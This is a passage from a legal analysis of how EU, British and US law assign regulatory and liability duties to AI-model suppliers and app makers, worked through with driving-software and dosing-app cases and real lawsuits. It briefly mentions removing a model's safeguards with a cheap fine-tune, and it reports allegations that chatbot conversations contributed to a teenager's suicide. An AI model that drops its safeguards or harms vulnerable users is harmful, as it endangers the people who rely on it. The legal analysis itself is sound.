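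An app maker that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of the modified model, with its own duties under Article 53. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes a provider if it modifies a model using more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. It then has to document only what it changed, including the new training data.

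Suppose a model took 10²⁵ operations to train. One third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes it with 10²² operations has used 0.1% of the original compute, and would have to do more than 300 times as much before it became a provider. The result depends heavily on the size of the original model:

| Compute used to train the original | Compute used to modify it | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a model provider? |
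|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 10²² | 0.1% | No |
| 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²² | 0.4% | No |
| 10²³ | 4 × 10²² | 40% | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifier can't find it out or estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to LexBlog. Suppose a supplier used 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model without systemic risk but didn't disclose the figure. The true threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, but a customer who couldn't estimate the compute would have to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10²², which is about 90 times lower. The customer could then have duties that it wouldn't have had if the supplier had disclosed the figure.

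Almost no ordinary app maker will get near either number. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If the clinic's software firm fine-tuned an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly one five-millionth of the original training compute if that was 10²⁵. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present, though more may later.

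The compute figure is a proxy. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a weak guide to this, because a small fine-tune can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, while a very large one might only improve its Finnish. An integrator can also make an app more dangerous without any training, by connecting the model to other software.

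Wang and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that regulators who target general-purpose models have to rely on technical features such as compute and model size, which are easy to define and measure but are often poor indicators of harm in a particular use. They favor regulating uses and their effects instead.

The threshold still has advantages. A company can work out before training whether it will count as the model's provider, and thousands of small firms avoid having to document models they barely changed. The threshold also determines only who the model's provider is, so the software firm remains the provider of the dosing app and has to test it, however little compute it used.

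The rule works worst when a company modifies an open model and publishes the result without building an app. If it removes the safeguards using little compute, it stays far below one third of the original training compute and owes no documentation under Article 53. The original developer's documents then describe a model that behaves differently from the published one. A company that used the altered version in a high-risk system could insist on a written agreement under Article 25, but other app makers would have no such right. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment, so the Commission could perhaps make an exception for a small change with serious effects.

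### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates after the change:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
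| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 25, for listed uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the clinic's model supplier already has duties under the Act, but the software firm's duties for high-risk systems don't start for another 20 months. Until then, the firm's duties to regulators come mainly from medical device law.

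A company that put a particular type and model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If an app calls a model over an API and the supplier replaces that model, the app's design has arguably changed even though the app maker has done nothing. The app maker could then lose its exemption without knowing it.

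The duties on medical devices may also shrink. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular high-risk requirements, including those in Article 25, if product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt the details.

### Why driving software is mostly outside the Act

Cars with automated driving are treated differently because the EU already approves vehicles under separate laws. Section B of the Act's first annex lists those laws, along with the laws on aircraft, ships and trains. AI that performs a safety function in one of these products can still be classed as high-risk, but almost none of the usual duties apply. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, with the same effect. Medical devices stay in Section A, where the full set of duties applies.

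The carmaker in the lorry crash therefore wouldn't have a provider's duties under the Act, and the driving software supplier wouldn't have to sign the written agreement that Article 25 requires. EU lawmakers expect vehicle law to eventually adopt the Act's technical requirements, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight, but Article 25 isn't one of them. Unless the Commission adds a similar duty to vehicle law, a carmaker will still depend on type-approval law and its own contract to get information from its supplier.

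The exclusion covers AI systems, not models, so a supplier whose general-purpose model answers a driver's questions still has to document that model under Article 53. A model that only drives is probably not general-purpose, even if its developer calls it a foundation model, because the Act's definition requires competence in a wide range of distinct tasks.

### American state laws

No US federal law assigns separate roles to suppliers and integrators of foundation models, as EU law does. Several states have passed AI laws, but each covers only part of the supply chain.

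California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers must report certain critical incidents. They must also publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that only builds an app on such a model has no duties under this law.

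New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies only to large developers. Wang and colleagues point out that a version of the bill defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary prediction software, although the bill's provisions on stolen model weights were clearly aimed at generative models.

Other laws apply to the organisation that uses the AI. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their treatment. California requires clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Neither rule requires anyone to test the software.

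Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, including those about health care. A company that intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as a developer, much as it can become a provider under Article 25. Legislators then delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they argued about a narrower replacement. The original text is therefore more useful as an example of how a state might divide the duties than as a guide to what a company in Colorado must do today.

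States can also use general laws against misleading customers or endangering the public. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, an integrator whose software summarised hospital patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the software made things up. California sued OpenAI, a supplier, on 16 November 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

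In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law.

### The clinic accident under each set of rules

If the accident happened in the EU today, the Commission could ask the model supplier whether it had updated its documentation when it replaced the model. A national authority could examine the dosing app under medical device law and ask the AI Office to obtain technical documents from the supplier. The supplier might well have complied with Article 53, even though its new model led to the overdose.

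From August 2028, assuming the app wasn't exempt as an older product, the software firm would bear the most responsibility. It would have to show that it had considered incomplete records, tested the app for accuracy and given nurses a realistic way to catch mistakes. The regulator could also examine its agreement with the supplier. An agreement that let the supplier replace the model without notice would be hard to reconcile with the firm's duty to control the app's risks. Both companies could face fines if the agreement left out help the firm needed. The clinic would have to explain why it imported weights without units and say whether it gave the nurse enough time to check doses.

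The software firm might try to argue that the supplier had become the provider of the app. The supplier is a third party, it changed the app's behaviour after the app went on sale, and the original assessment may not have foreseen the change. On a literal reading, that could be a substantial modification. I doubt

 that a regulator would accept this, because the supplier changed its model for all customers and may never have heard of the dosing app, while the software firm chose to rely on a model name whose contents could change. If the argument did succeed, the software firm would stop being the provider of an app that it was still selling.

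California's frontier AI law would cover the supplier if its model was large enough. The supplier might have had to publish a report on the new model, which could at least have alerted the software firm to the replacement. The overdose would fall far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In Texas, the clinic would have had to tell the child's parents that it used AI. Neither state's AI law would have required the software firm to test what happened when a weight had no unit.

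The Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medical devices, might fill that gap. If the app is a device, the software firm answers to the agency as the app's manufacturer. Congress has excluded from the definition of a device some software that advises health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The firm would have a weak claim to this exclusion if the dosing app displayed only "308 milligrams". Also showing the weight and unit used in the calculation would strengthen the claim, and would have given the nurse a better chance of noticing the mistake.

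## When injured people can sue the supplier in Europe and Britain

A regulator can fine the companies behind the lorry crash or the overdose, but the lorry driver and the child's family have to claim compensation separately. In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 law that governs such claims. It covers products that first go on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A car sold before then stays under the 1985 rules, so both laws will apply for years.

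Liability is strict under both. The biggest change for AI is that software now counts as a product. Under the old law, lawyers disagreed about whether a program supplied without a disk or machine was one. The Directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, and treats the developer as a manufacturer.

The dosing app is therefore a product, and the foundation model behind it is very probably a component. The Directive defines a component as any item, physical or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. This includes a "related service", a digital service the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

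Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A model supplier might argue that an output such as "308 milligrams" is also only information. That argument looks weak for an app that clinics buy to calculate doses, but it might be stronger for a general chatbot that answers a health question.

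The Directive compensates people for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and companies can't use it to claim for their own losses. The European Commission proposed separate fault-based rules for AI claims but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

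### Whom an injured person can sue

The maker of the finished product is liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to add. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's maker is also liable, jointly and severally with the product's maker.

| Situation | Whom the injured person can sue |
|---|---|
| A carmaker installs defective driving software from a supplier | Carmaker and supplier |
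| A company sells another developer's app under its own brand | Brand owner and developer |
| An app maker builds in a defective open-source component that volunteers publish without commercial purpose | App maker only |
| A customer connects an app that the device's maker never approved, and the app is defective | The app's maker |
| A company substantially modifies a product without the maker's consent and resells it | The company that modified it, unless the defect lies in a part it didn't affect; the original maker for defects that were already there |

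A supplier outside the EU remains liable, but suing it may be slow and expensive. The injured person can therefore also sue the importer of the product or component, or the supplier's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that handles at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch can be liable instead. This rule helps more with physical goods than with a model supplied to Europe over an API.

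In the white-label case, one company writes the software and another sells it under its own name. The Directive counts the brand owner as a manufacturer if it uses its name or trademark to present itself as one. The 1985 law had almost the same rule, and the EU's highest court applied it strictly in 2022. A Philips-branded coffee machine had caused a fire in Finland, and an insurer that had paid for the damage sought the money from Philips. Philips replied that its subsidiary Saeco had made the machine, and Saeco's name was on it too. The court held that putting the Philips name on the machine was enough to make Philips count as its manufacturer.

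If a chain of clinics sold the dosing app under its own name, the chain would be liable to an injured patient, as would the firm that developed the app. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

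The Directive exempts open-source software only if nobody develops or supplies it in the course of business. Uploading code to a public site does not by itself make the developer liable, but charging for it does, and so does asking for users' personal data for most purposes. It is unclear how this applies to a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. The Directive also describes open-source software as free for anyone to run, change and share. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses, so a company using one might not get the exemption even if it made no money from the model.

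### Control after the sale

Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if a product was safe when it left the factory and became defective later. The Directive keeps this defence except for defects in software still within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component or update, authorises or consents to somebody else doing so, or can still send updates itself or through another company.

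This covers nearly every connected car. A carmaker that releases its supplier's update can't defend against a claim by pointing out that the car was safe when it was sold. But a manufacturer doesn't consent to an outside product merely by making a connection possible or failing to forbid it, so a carmaker wouldn't normally be liable for an outside app that an owner had linked to the car.

A manufacturer can also be liable when an update is missing. The Directive doesn't require companies to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have sent one can't use the later-defect defence if the product became unsafe without it. The manufacturer can avoid liability if it sent the update and the owner failed to install it. The position is less certain for a supplier that writes a fix the carmaker refuses to release. The supplier could argue that it didn't control the release, and the carmaker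 would find that hard to deny.

The law treats a substantially modified product as a new product. If product-safety law for that type of product sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and adds a hazard or increases the risk. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period. An update that raised a car from Level 2 to Level 3 might well count as substantial. If a carmaker sent such an update in 2027 to a car it had sold in 2025, the owner could argue that the new Directive covered the car.

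### What the injured person has to prove

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. In deciding whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, the court considers how the product may learn after sale, which other products people will foreseeably use with it, and how they may foreseeably misuse it, including through lack of concentration. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

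Companies hold much of the evidence about their AI. If the injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which may involve compiling new documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes this as a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

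The Directive gives this right only against a defendant and leaves access to other companies' documents to national law. A lorry driver who sued only the carmaker might get the crash recording but not the supplier's notes on why it gave radar echoes less weight, which is a practical reason to sue both.

Several presumptions make the claim easier to prove. The court presumes that the product is defective if the company doesn't disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes. Failing to fit a data recorder that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm.

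The most useful presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The injured person then has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. They don't need to explain how the AI works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and the Directive doesn't require it to prove from the start that its product was safe.

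### When the supplier escapes, and who repays whom

A component maker has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. Suppose a carmaker receives complaints about false alarms and orders its supplier to write software that never brakes for a radar echo alone. If the car then hits a stopped lorry, the supplier has a good defence and the carmaker alone is liable.

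Any manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This means the most advanced knowledge available anywhere during the whole time the manufacturer controlled the product, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Countries may withdraw this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

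A company that has paid the injured person can seek a share from the others under national law. However, an integrator can agree by contract not to seek recovery from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Under EU rules, such an enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting any companies linked to it.

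The small supplier gets this protection only if the integrator agrees to it. Like any other contract term, it doesn't limit what the supplier owes the injured person.

### The lorry crash under the EU rules

In many EU countries, the car's motor insurer would probably pay the lorry driver first. If the carmaker sold the car after 8 December 2026, the Directive allows an insurer that has taken over an injured person's rights to bring the claim in their place. The customer who was reading email may need the Directive more, because a policy that covers harm to others may not cover the customer's own injuries.

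Either could sue both the carmaker and the supplier. A car that drives itself into a stopped lorry without braking arguably shows an obvious malfunction, even though each component did what its designers intended. If the court disagreed because low sun is a difficult condition, the injured person could turn to the presumption for complex cases. The carmaker couldn't use the later-defect defence, since it released the update itself. It also couldn't argue that the effect of glare on cameras was scientifically unknown.

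The supplier would try to blame the low camera, which was part of the carmaker's design. This defence would be strong if the carmaker had moved the camera without telling the supplier, but much weaker if the supplier knew, or could easily have found out, where the camera was. The supplier wrote the update for this car, and people are entitled to expect the update to work with the car's actual sensors.

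Suppose the lorry driver's loss is €600,000, and a national court later decides that the supplier should bear 40% of it. If the carmaker has paid everything, it can recover €240,000 from the supplier. If the supplier was a small enterprise with a valid waiver, the carmaker recovers nothing. If the driver instead collects the whole sum from the supplier, the supplier has to pursue the carmaker for €360,000, and a young company could run out of money while it waits.

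### The overdose under the EU rules

The child's family could sue the software firm as the maker of the app and the model supplier as the maker of a component. The clinic isn't a manufacturer, so any claim against it would depend on national law about medical mistakes. The companies couldn't reduce what they owe the child by blaming the nurse or the missing units, because another party's error doesn't lower a manufacturer's liability under the Directive.

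The app presented a dose as certain when the unit of weight was unknown. The firm could foresee that a busy nurse might accept it, so the app would still be defective despite the requirement for a professional check. The firm would argue that the app was safe until the supplier replaced the model, but a court would probably treat the replacement as within the firm's control, because the firm had built the model into its app and accepted terms that let the supplier change it. That is harsh on a firm that didn't know about the change, but leaving the child without compensation would be harsher.

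The claim against the supplier is harder because the family would have to show that the model itself was defective. It isn't enough that the previous version asked for missing units, since under the Directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The supplier could also argue that the defect lay in the design of the app, which sent a number without a unit. This defence has a better chance here than in the driving case, because the supplier knew far less about the app than a supplier of driving AI knows about a car. But the supplier allowed medical use, and guessing a unit in a dosing question is dangerous in almost any app.

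If both companies were liable, the family could collect the full amount from the supplier, which has more money. If the software firm paid first, it could seek a share from the supplier, subject to their contract. The waiver for small firms wouldn't help the software firm, because the waiver protects small suppliers and here the small company is the integrator. If the supplier proved its design defence and the software firm couldn't pay, the family would have to rely on a claim against the clinic or on whatever compensation scheme the country had.

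### Which countries have adopted the Directive

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each of the 27 member states has until 9 December 2026 to pass its own law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

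Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it applies from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the EU deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. The injured person may have to sue the state for the loss its delay caused.

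The national laws won't be identical either. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. This would help people suing over AI, but the Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary that threshold, so a court may have to decide whether they can.

### Britain's insurer-first rule

The Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland has to implement it by the same deadline, according to *Transposition Time* by the law firm CMS. Britain has chosen a quicker route to compensation for accidents caused by self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anything was defective or that anyone was careless.

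In the lorry crash, the insurer would pay both the lorry driver and the customer in the car. An ordinary motor policy usually wouldn't compensate a driver for a crash their own car had caused. The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame. It can also refuse to cover a policyholder who altered the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, but it must still pay other people who were hurt. The rule doesn't cover Level 2 cars, and it will matter more once the authorisation scheme opens.

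After settling, the insurer can claim against anyone who would have been liable to the injured person. Its money, experts and records of other crashes make it much better equipped than the lorry driver to argue with a carmaker about radar. But it faces the same legal difficulties as the injured person, because it has to prove negligence or bring a strict liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's version of the old EU rules.

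The 1987 Act covers "goods" and electricity, and doesn't mention software. A car is clearly a product, so a carmaker can be liable for a car with bad software. It is much less certain that the software's supplier has made a product. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held that software delivered electronically was not "goods" under a law about sales agents. Three years later the EU's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in the same dispute, but neither court was interpreting the 1987 Act.

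The update also makes the insurer's claim harder, because the 1987 Act gives a producer a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product, with no exception for later software. The carmaker could argue that the car braked for stopped lorries when it was sold. The insurer might reply that the badly placed camera was there from the start, or it might have to prove that the carmaker tested the update carelessly. The EU Directive removes that defence for updates, so the same carmaker could be strictly liable in Germany but have a defence in Britain.

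The clinic case would be even harder, because no insurer has to pay first. The app is standalone software, so strict liability might not apply to either company. The family would probably start with a negligence claim against the clinic, and might also have to prove negligence by the software firm or the model supplier.

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the review covers which products should count, who should be liable and who has to prove what. The consultation paper, as summarised on the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. It would also restart the ten-year limit when a producer substantially modifies a product,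 as the EU does. For the lorry crash, much would depend on how the Commission rewrote the defence for defects that appear after sale.

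## When injured people can sue the supplier in the United States

In the United States, a supplier that sells a sound component is usually not liable for an accident, but it can be if it helped build that component into the product. The law may therefore treat a company that tunes driving software for one car differently from a company that sells the same foundation model to every customer.

Congress has passed no liability law for AI or self-driving cars, so injured people mostly sue under state law, for negligence or strict product liability. The rules vary by state, but judges often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted this summary of the law in 1997. It binds courts only in states that have accepted it.

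### The component-parts rule

Under section 5 of the Restatement, a supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A factory accident shows how the rule protects suppliers. In 1996 McArthur Davis, a worker at a Sharp microwave oven plant in Memphis, reached into the last in a line of metal presses to clear scrap. A colleague restarted the line and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had made the presses and fitted each one with a light curtain, which stops the line when anything breaks its beam. Another company, Orii, had designed the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put an unloading robot inside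 the last curtain's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off.

Davis settled with Orii. His own expert criticised the line rather than the press itself, and a federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. An appeal court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state had a component-parts rule. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee court held that it did and adopted section 5. It drew on the reasoning that, without the rule, a maker of presses would have to hire experts to check factories it had no part in designing. The court also discussed an earlier case in which a furnace maker knew how its customer planned to install the furnace, but was held not liable when a worker fell into the open pit that the customer had left around it.

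The main dispute is therefore over what counts as a "substantial part." According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier takes a substantial part if it designs a component specifically for the customer's product, helps change the product to fit the component, or plays a large role in choosing which component to use. Building a component to the buyer's specifications doesn't count, and neither does technical advice on its own. Real projects rarely fit these categories neatly, and Fischer (2002), a law professor, found that the cases on component suppliers often look contradictory on the surface.

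### What a supplier can leave to a knowledgeable buyer

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. A supplier of a sound component generally has no duty to warn people about dangers that the buyer creates by building it into something else. In a case described in a federal Fifth Circuit opinion, a trial court applied this rule to Fuji, which had made a generator's engine but not the generator itself, and held that Fuji owed no duty to the people whose deaths had led to the lawsuit.

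If the component itself is dangerous, the supplier may still have a defence when it sells to a sophisticated buyer, one that knows or should know of the danger. California's highest court set out a version of this defence in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). The supplier must have adequately warned the buyer or sold to a sophisticated one, and it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn everyone else.

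The defence can fail if the supplier didn't actually rely on the buyer to warn users. Special Electric had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which probably knew as much about asbestos as any company in the country. The court still upheld the jury's verdict against Special Electric, because the evidence didn't compel the conclusion that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn users.

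A large carmaker is a sophisticated buyer of brakes and cameras, but that is more doubtful for a neural network it can't inspect, particularly if the supplier has just changed how the network weighs radar against cameras. The clinic's software firm knows even less about its model. Nobody had told the firm that the model had stopped prompting for missing units, so it could hardly pass on a warning.

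### A general model sold unaltered

In the clinic case, the supplier sold the same model to thousands of customers and took no part in integrating it into the dosing app. The law firm Hodgson Russ notes that companies selling off-the-shelf components often avoid liability in this way. Even if the supplier had known that a customer was building a dosing app, the furnace case suggests that knowledge alone wouldn't make it liable.

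The child's family would have to show that the model itself was defective. In many states, a plaintiff claiming a design defect must identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. The family has an unusually good one, because the supplier's previous model prompted for the missing unit. The supplier would argue that the new model was better overall and that a general model doesn't have to be designed around one customer's app. The second argument is weaker because the supplier's terms allowed medical use.

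A court may first have to decide whether the model is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as physical goods, but includes other things that are sold and used in a similar way. Hilbert reports that most courts dealing with digital services have examined individual design features without deciding that the whole service is a product. If a court refused to apply product law to the model, the family could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the supplier was careless in releasing the new version.

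The supplier's position would change if its engineers had worked on the app. Suppose they had fine-tuned the model on the firm's records and written a system prompt telling it to reply with only a number. The model might be sound for other customers, but the supplier would have helped create the combination that hurt the child.

### A driving stack tuned for one car

The lorry crash fits the second part of section 5 much better. The supplier wrote its update for this car, and the crash did not depend on a broken component. The danger came from combining software that relied on the camera with a camera that glare could blind. If a jury found that this combination made the car defective, the supplier could be liable even if its software alone was not defective.

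The supplier's best defense would be that it followed the carmaker's specifications. That would work if the carmaker had ordered software that never brakes for a radar echo alone, but here the carmaker passed on complaints about false braking and the supplier chose the remedy. The supplier might also argue that section 5 covers a product's original design, not updates sent after sale. This argument seems weak when the update determines whether the car brakes, though the rule dates from a time when components rarely changed once sold.

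Under this rule, a supplier that visits the test track, studies the camera's position and helps the carmaker adjust the software is more likely to be liable if a crash happens, even though its help makes a crash less likely. It would have a better defence if it sent the software with a list of assumptions and took no part in the integration. Veen (2009), in *Products liability*, advised lawyers for injured people to use the exchange of evidence before trial to defeat the component-parts defence. For driving software, this would mean obtaining the two companies' test reports and messages about integration.

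However, suppliers have less incentive to stay out of integration than it seems. A carmaker is unlikely to license a driving system from a supplier that won't help fit it to the car, and a supplier that ignores an obvious mismatch risks a negligence claim. Model suppliers with standard terms can stay out of integration much more easily.

### How juries divide the loss

If several parties contributed to an accident, the jury usually gives each a percentage of the fault. That can include the injured person, whose compensation falls accordingly. What a percentage is worth depends on the state. Suppose the lorry driver's loss is $1 million, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the carmaker and 40% on the supplier:

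| State | Most the driver can collect from the carmaker | Most the driver can collect from the supplier | Total if the supplier can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $600,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Texas | $1 million, because its share is over half | $400,000 | $1 million |
| California, if both are strictly liable for the same defective product | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The figures for Florida may be too low. The maker of a finished product is generally liable for defective parts it installs, so a court might add the supplier's share to the carmaker's. But where each defendant pays only its own share, suing only one company is risky. If only the carmaker is sued, it can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the supplier, and nobody then pays that part.

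### Benavides v. Tesla, with one company behind the car

The best-known American verdict on driving software involves Tesla, which made both the car and the software. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

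Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had monitored their attention poorly and had oversold the system. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla had sold a defectively designed car and failed to warn about it. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

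The jury valued the losses at $129 million. Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish serious misconduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Because Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share, the plaintiffs couldn't collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

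Robertson (2024) predicted much the same division in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, a year before the verdict. Carmakers maintain that the driver of a Level 2 car is fully responsible because the driver has to supervise the system. Robertson argued that this was probably wrong in law, since carmakers encourage people to trust the system and that trust slows their reactions. *Benavides* shows that a Level 2 label doesn't protect the company behind the software, though one jury verdict doesn't settle the matter.

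If Tesla had licensed the software from a supplier, most of the evidence about marketing, permitted roads and driver monitoring would still have counted against the carmaker. The software's failure to stop for the junction or the parked SUV would have counted against the supplier as well. The jury could have split the 33% between them. If it had given the carmaker 23% and the supplier 10%, their shares would have been about $29.7 million and $12.9 million. Punitive damages would have depended on what each company had done. A supplier that had told the carmaker in writing to keep the system off such roads might have paid none.

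The evidence would also have been harder to assemble. Tesla said it couldn't find crucial crash data, which an expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered from the car's own computer. If the carmaker had licensed the system from a supplier, the plaintiffs might have needed the carmaker's recording and the supplier's tools to interpret it.

Earlier versions of Autopilot used vision technology from a supplier, Mobileye, until the companies fell out in 2016 after another fatal crash. Mobileye's chairman publicly accused Tesla of pushing the limits of safety, and Tesla disputed Mobileye's account of the break. A jury would hear the same kind of argument between supplier and product maker in a case about licensed software.

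### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google.

Character.AI's founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start the company. In 2024 Google hired them back and paid to license the company's technology. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app had begun at Google, and that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to the app's development. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed the app.

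In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies had argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they were speech, which left the question open.

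Conway let the claim against Google proceed under the component-parts rule. Google could be liable as a component maker if, as Garcia alleged, it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app and the result was defective. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, partly by supplying computing power.

The ruling is the closest American courts have come to applying section 5 to a foundation model, but it came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Garcia also alleged an unusually close relationship, in which the same engineers had worked on the model at one company and the app at the other. A supplier that sells access through an API and did no work on the app could show fairly easily that its case is different.

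In January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms, so the public doesn't know how much Google paid or whether it thought it would lose.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

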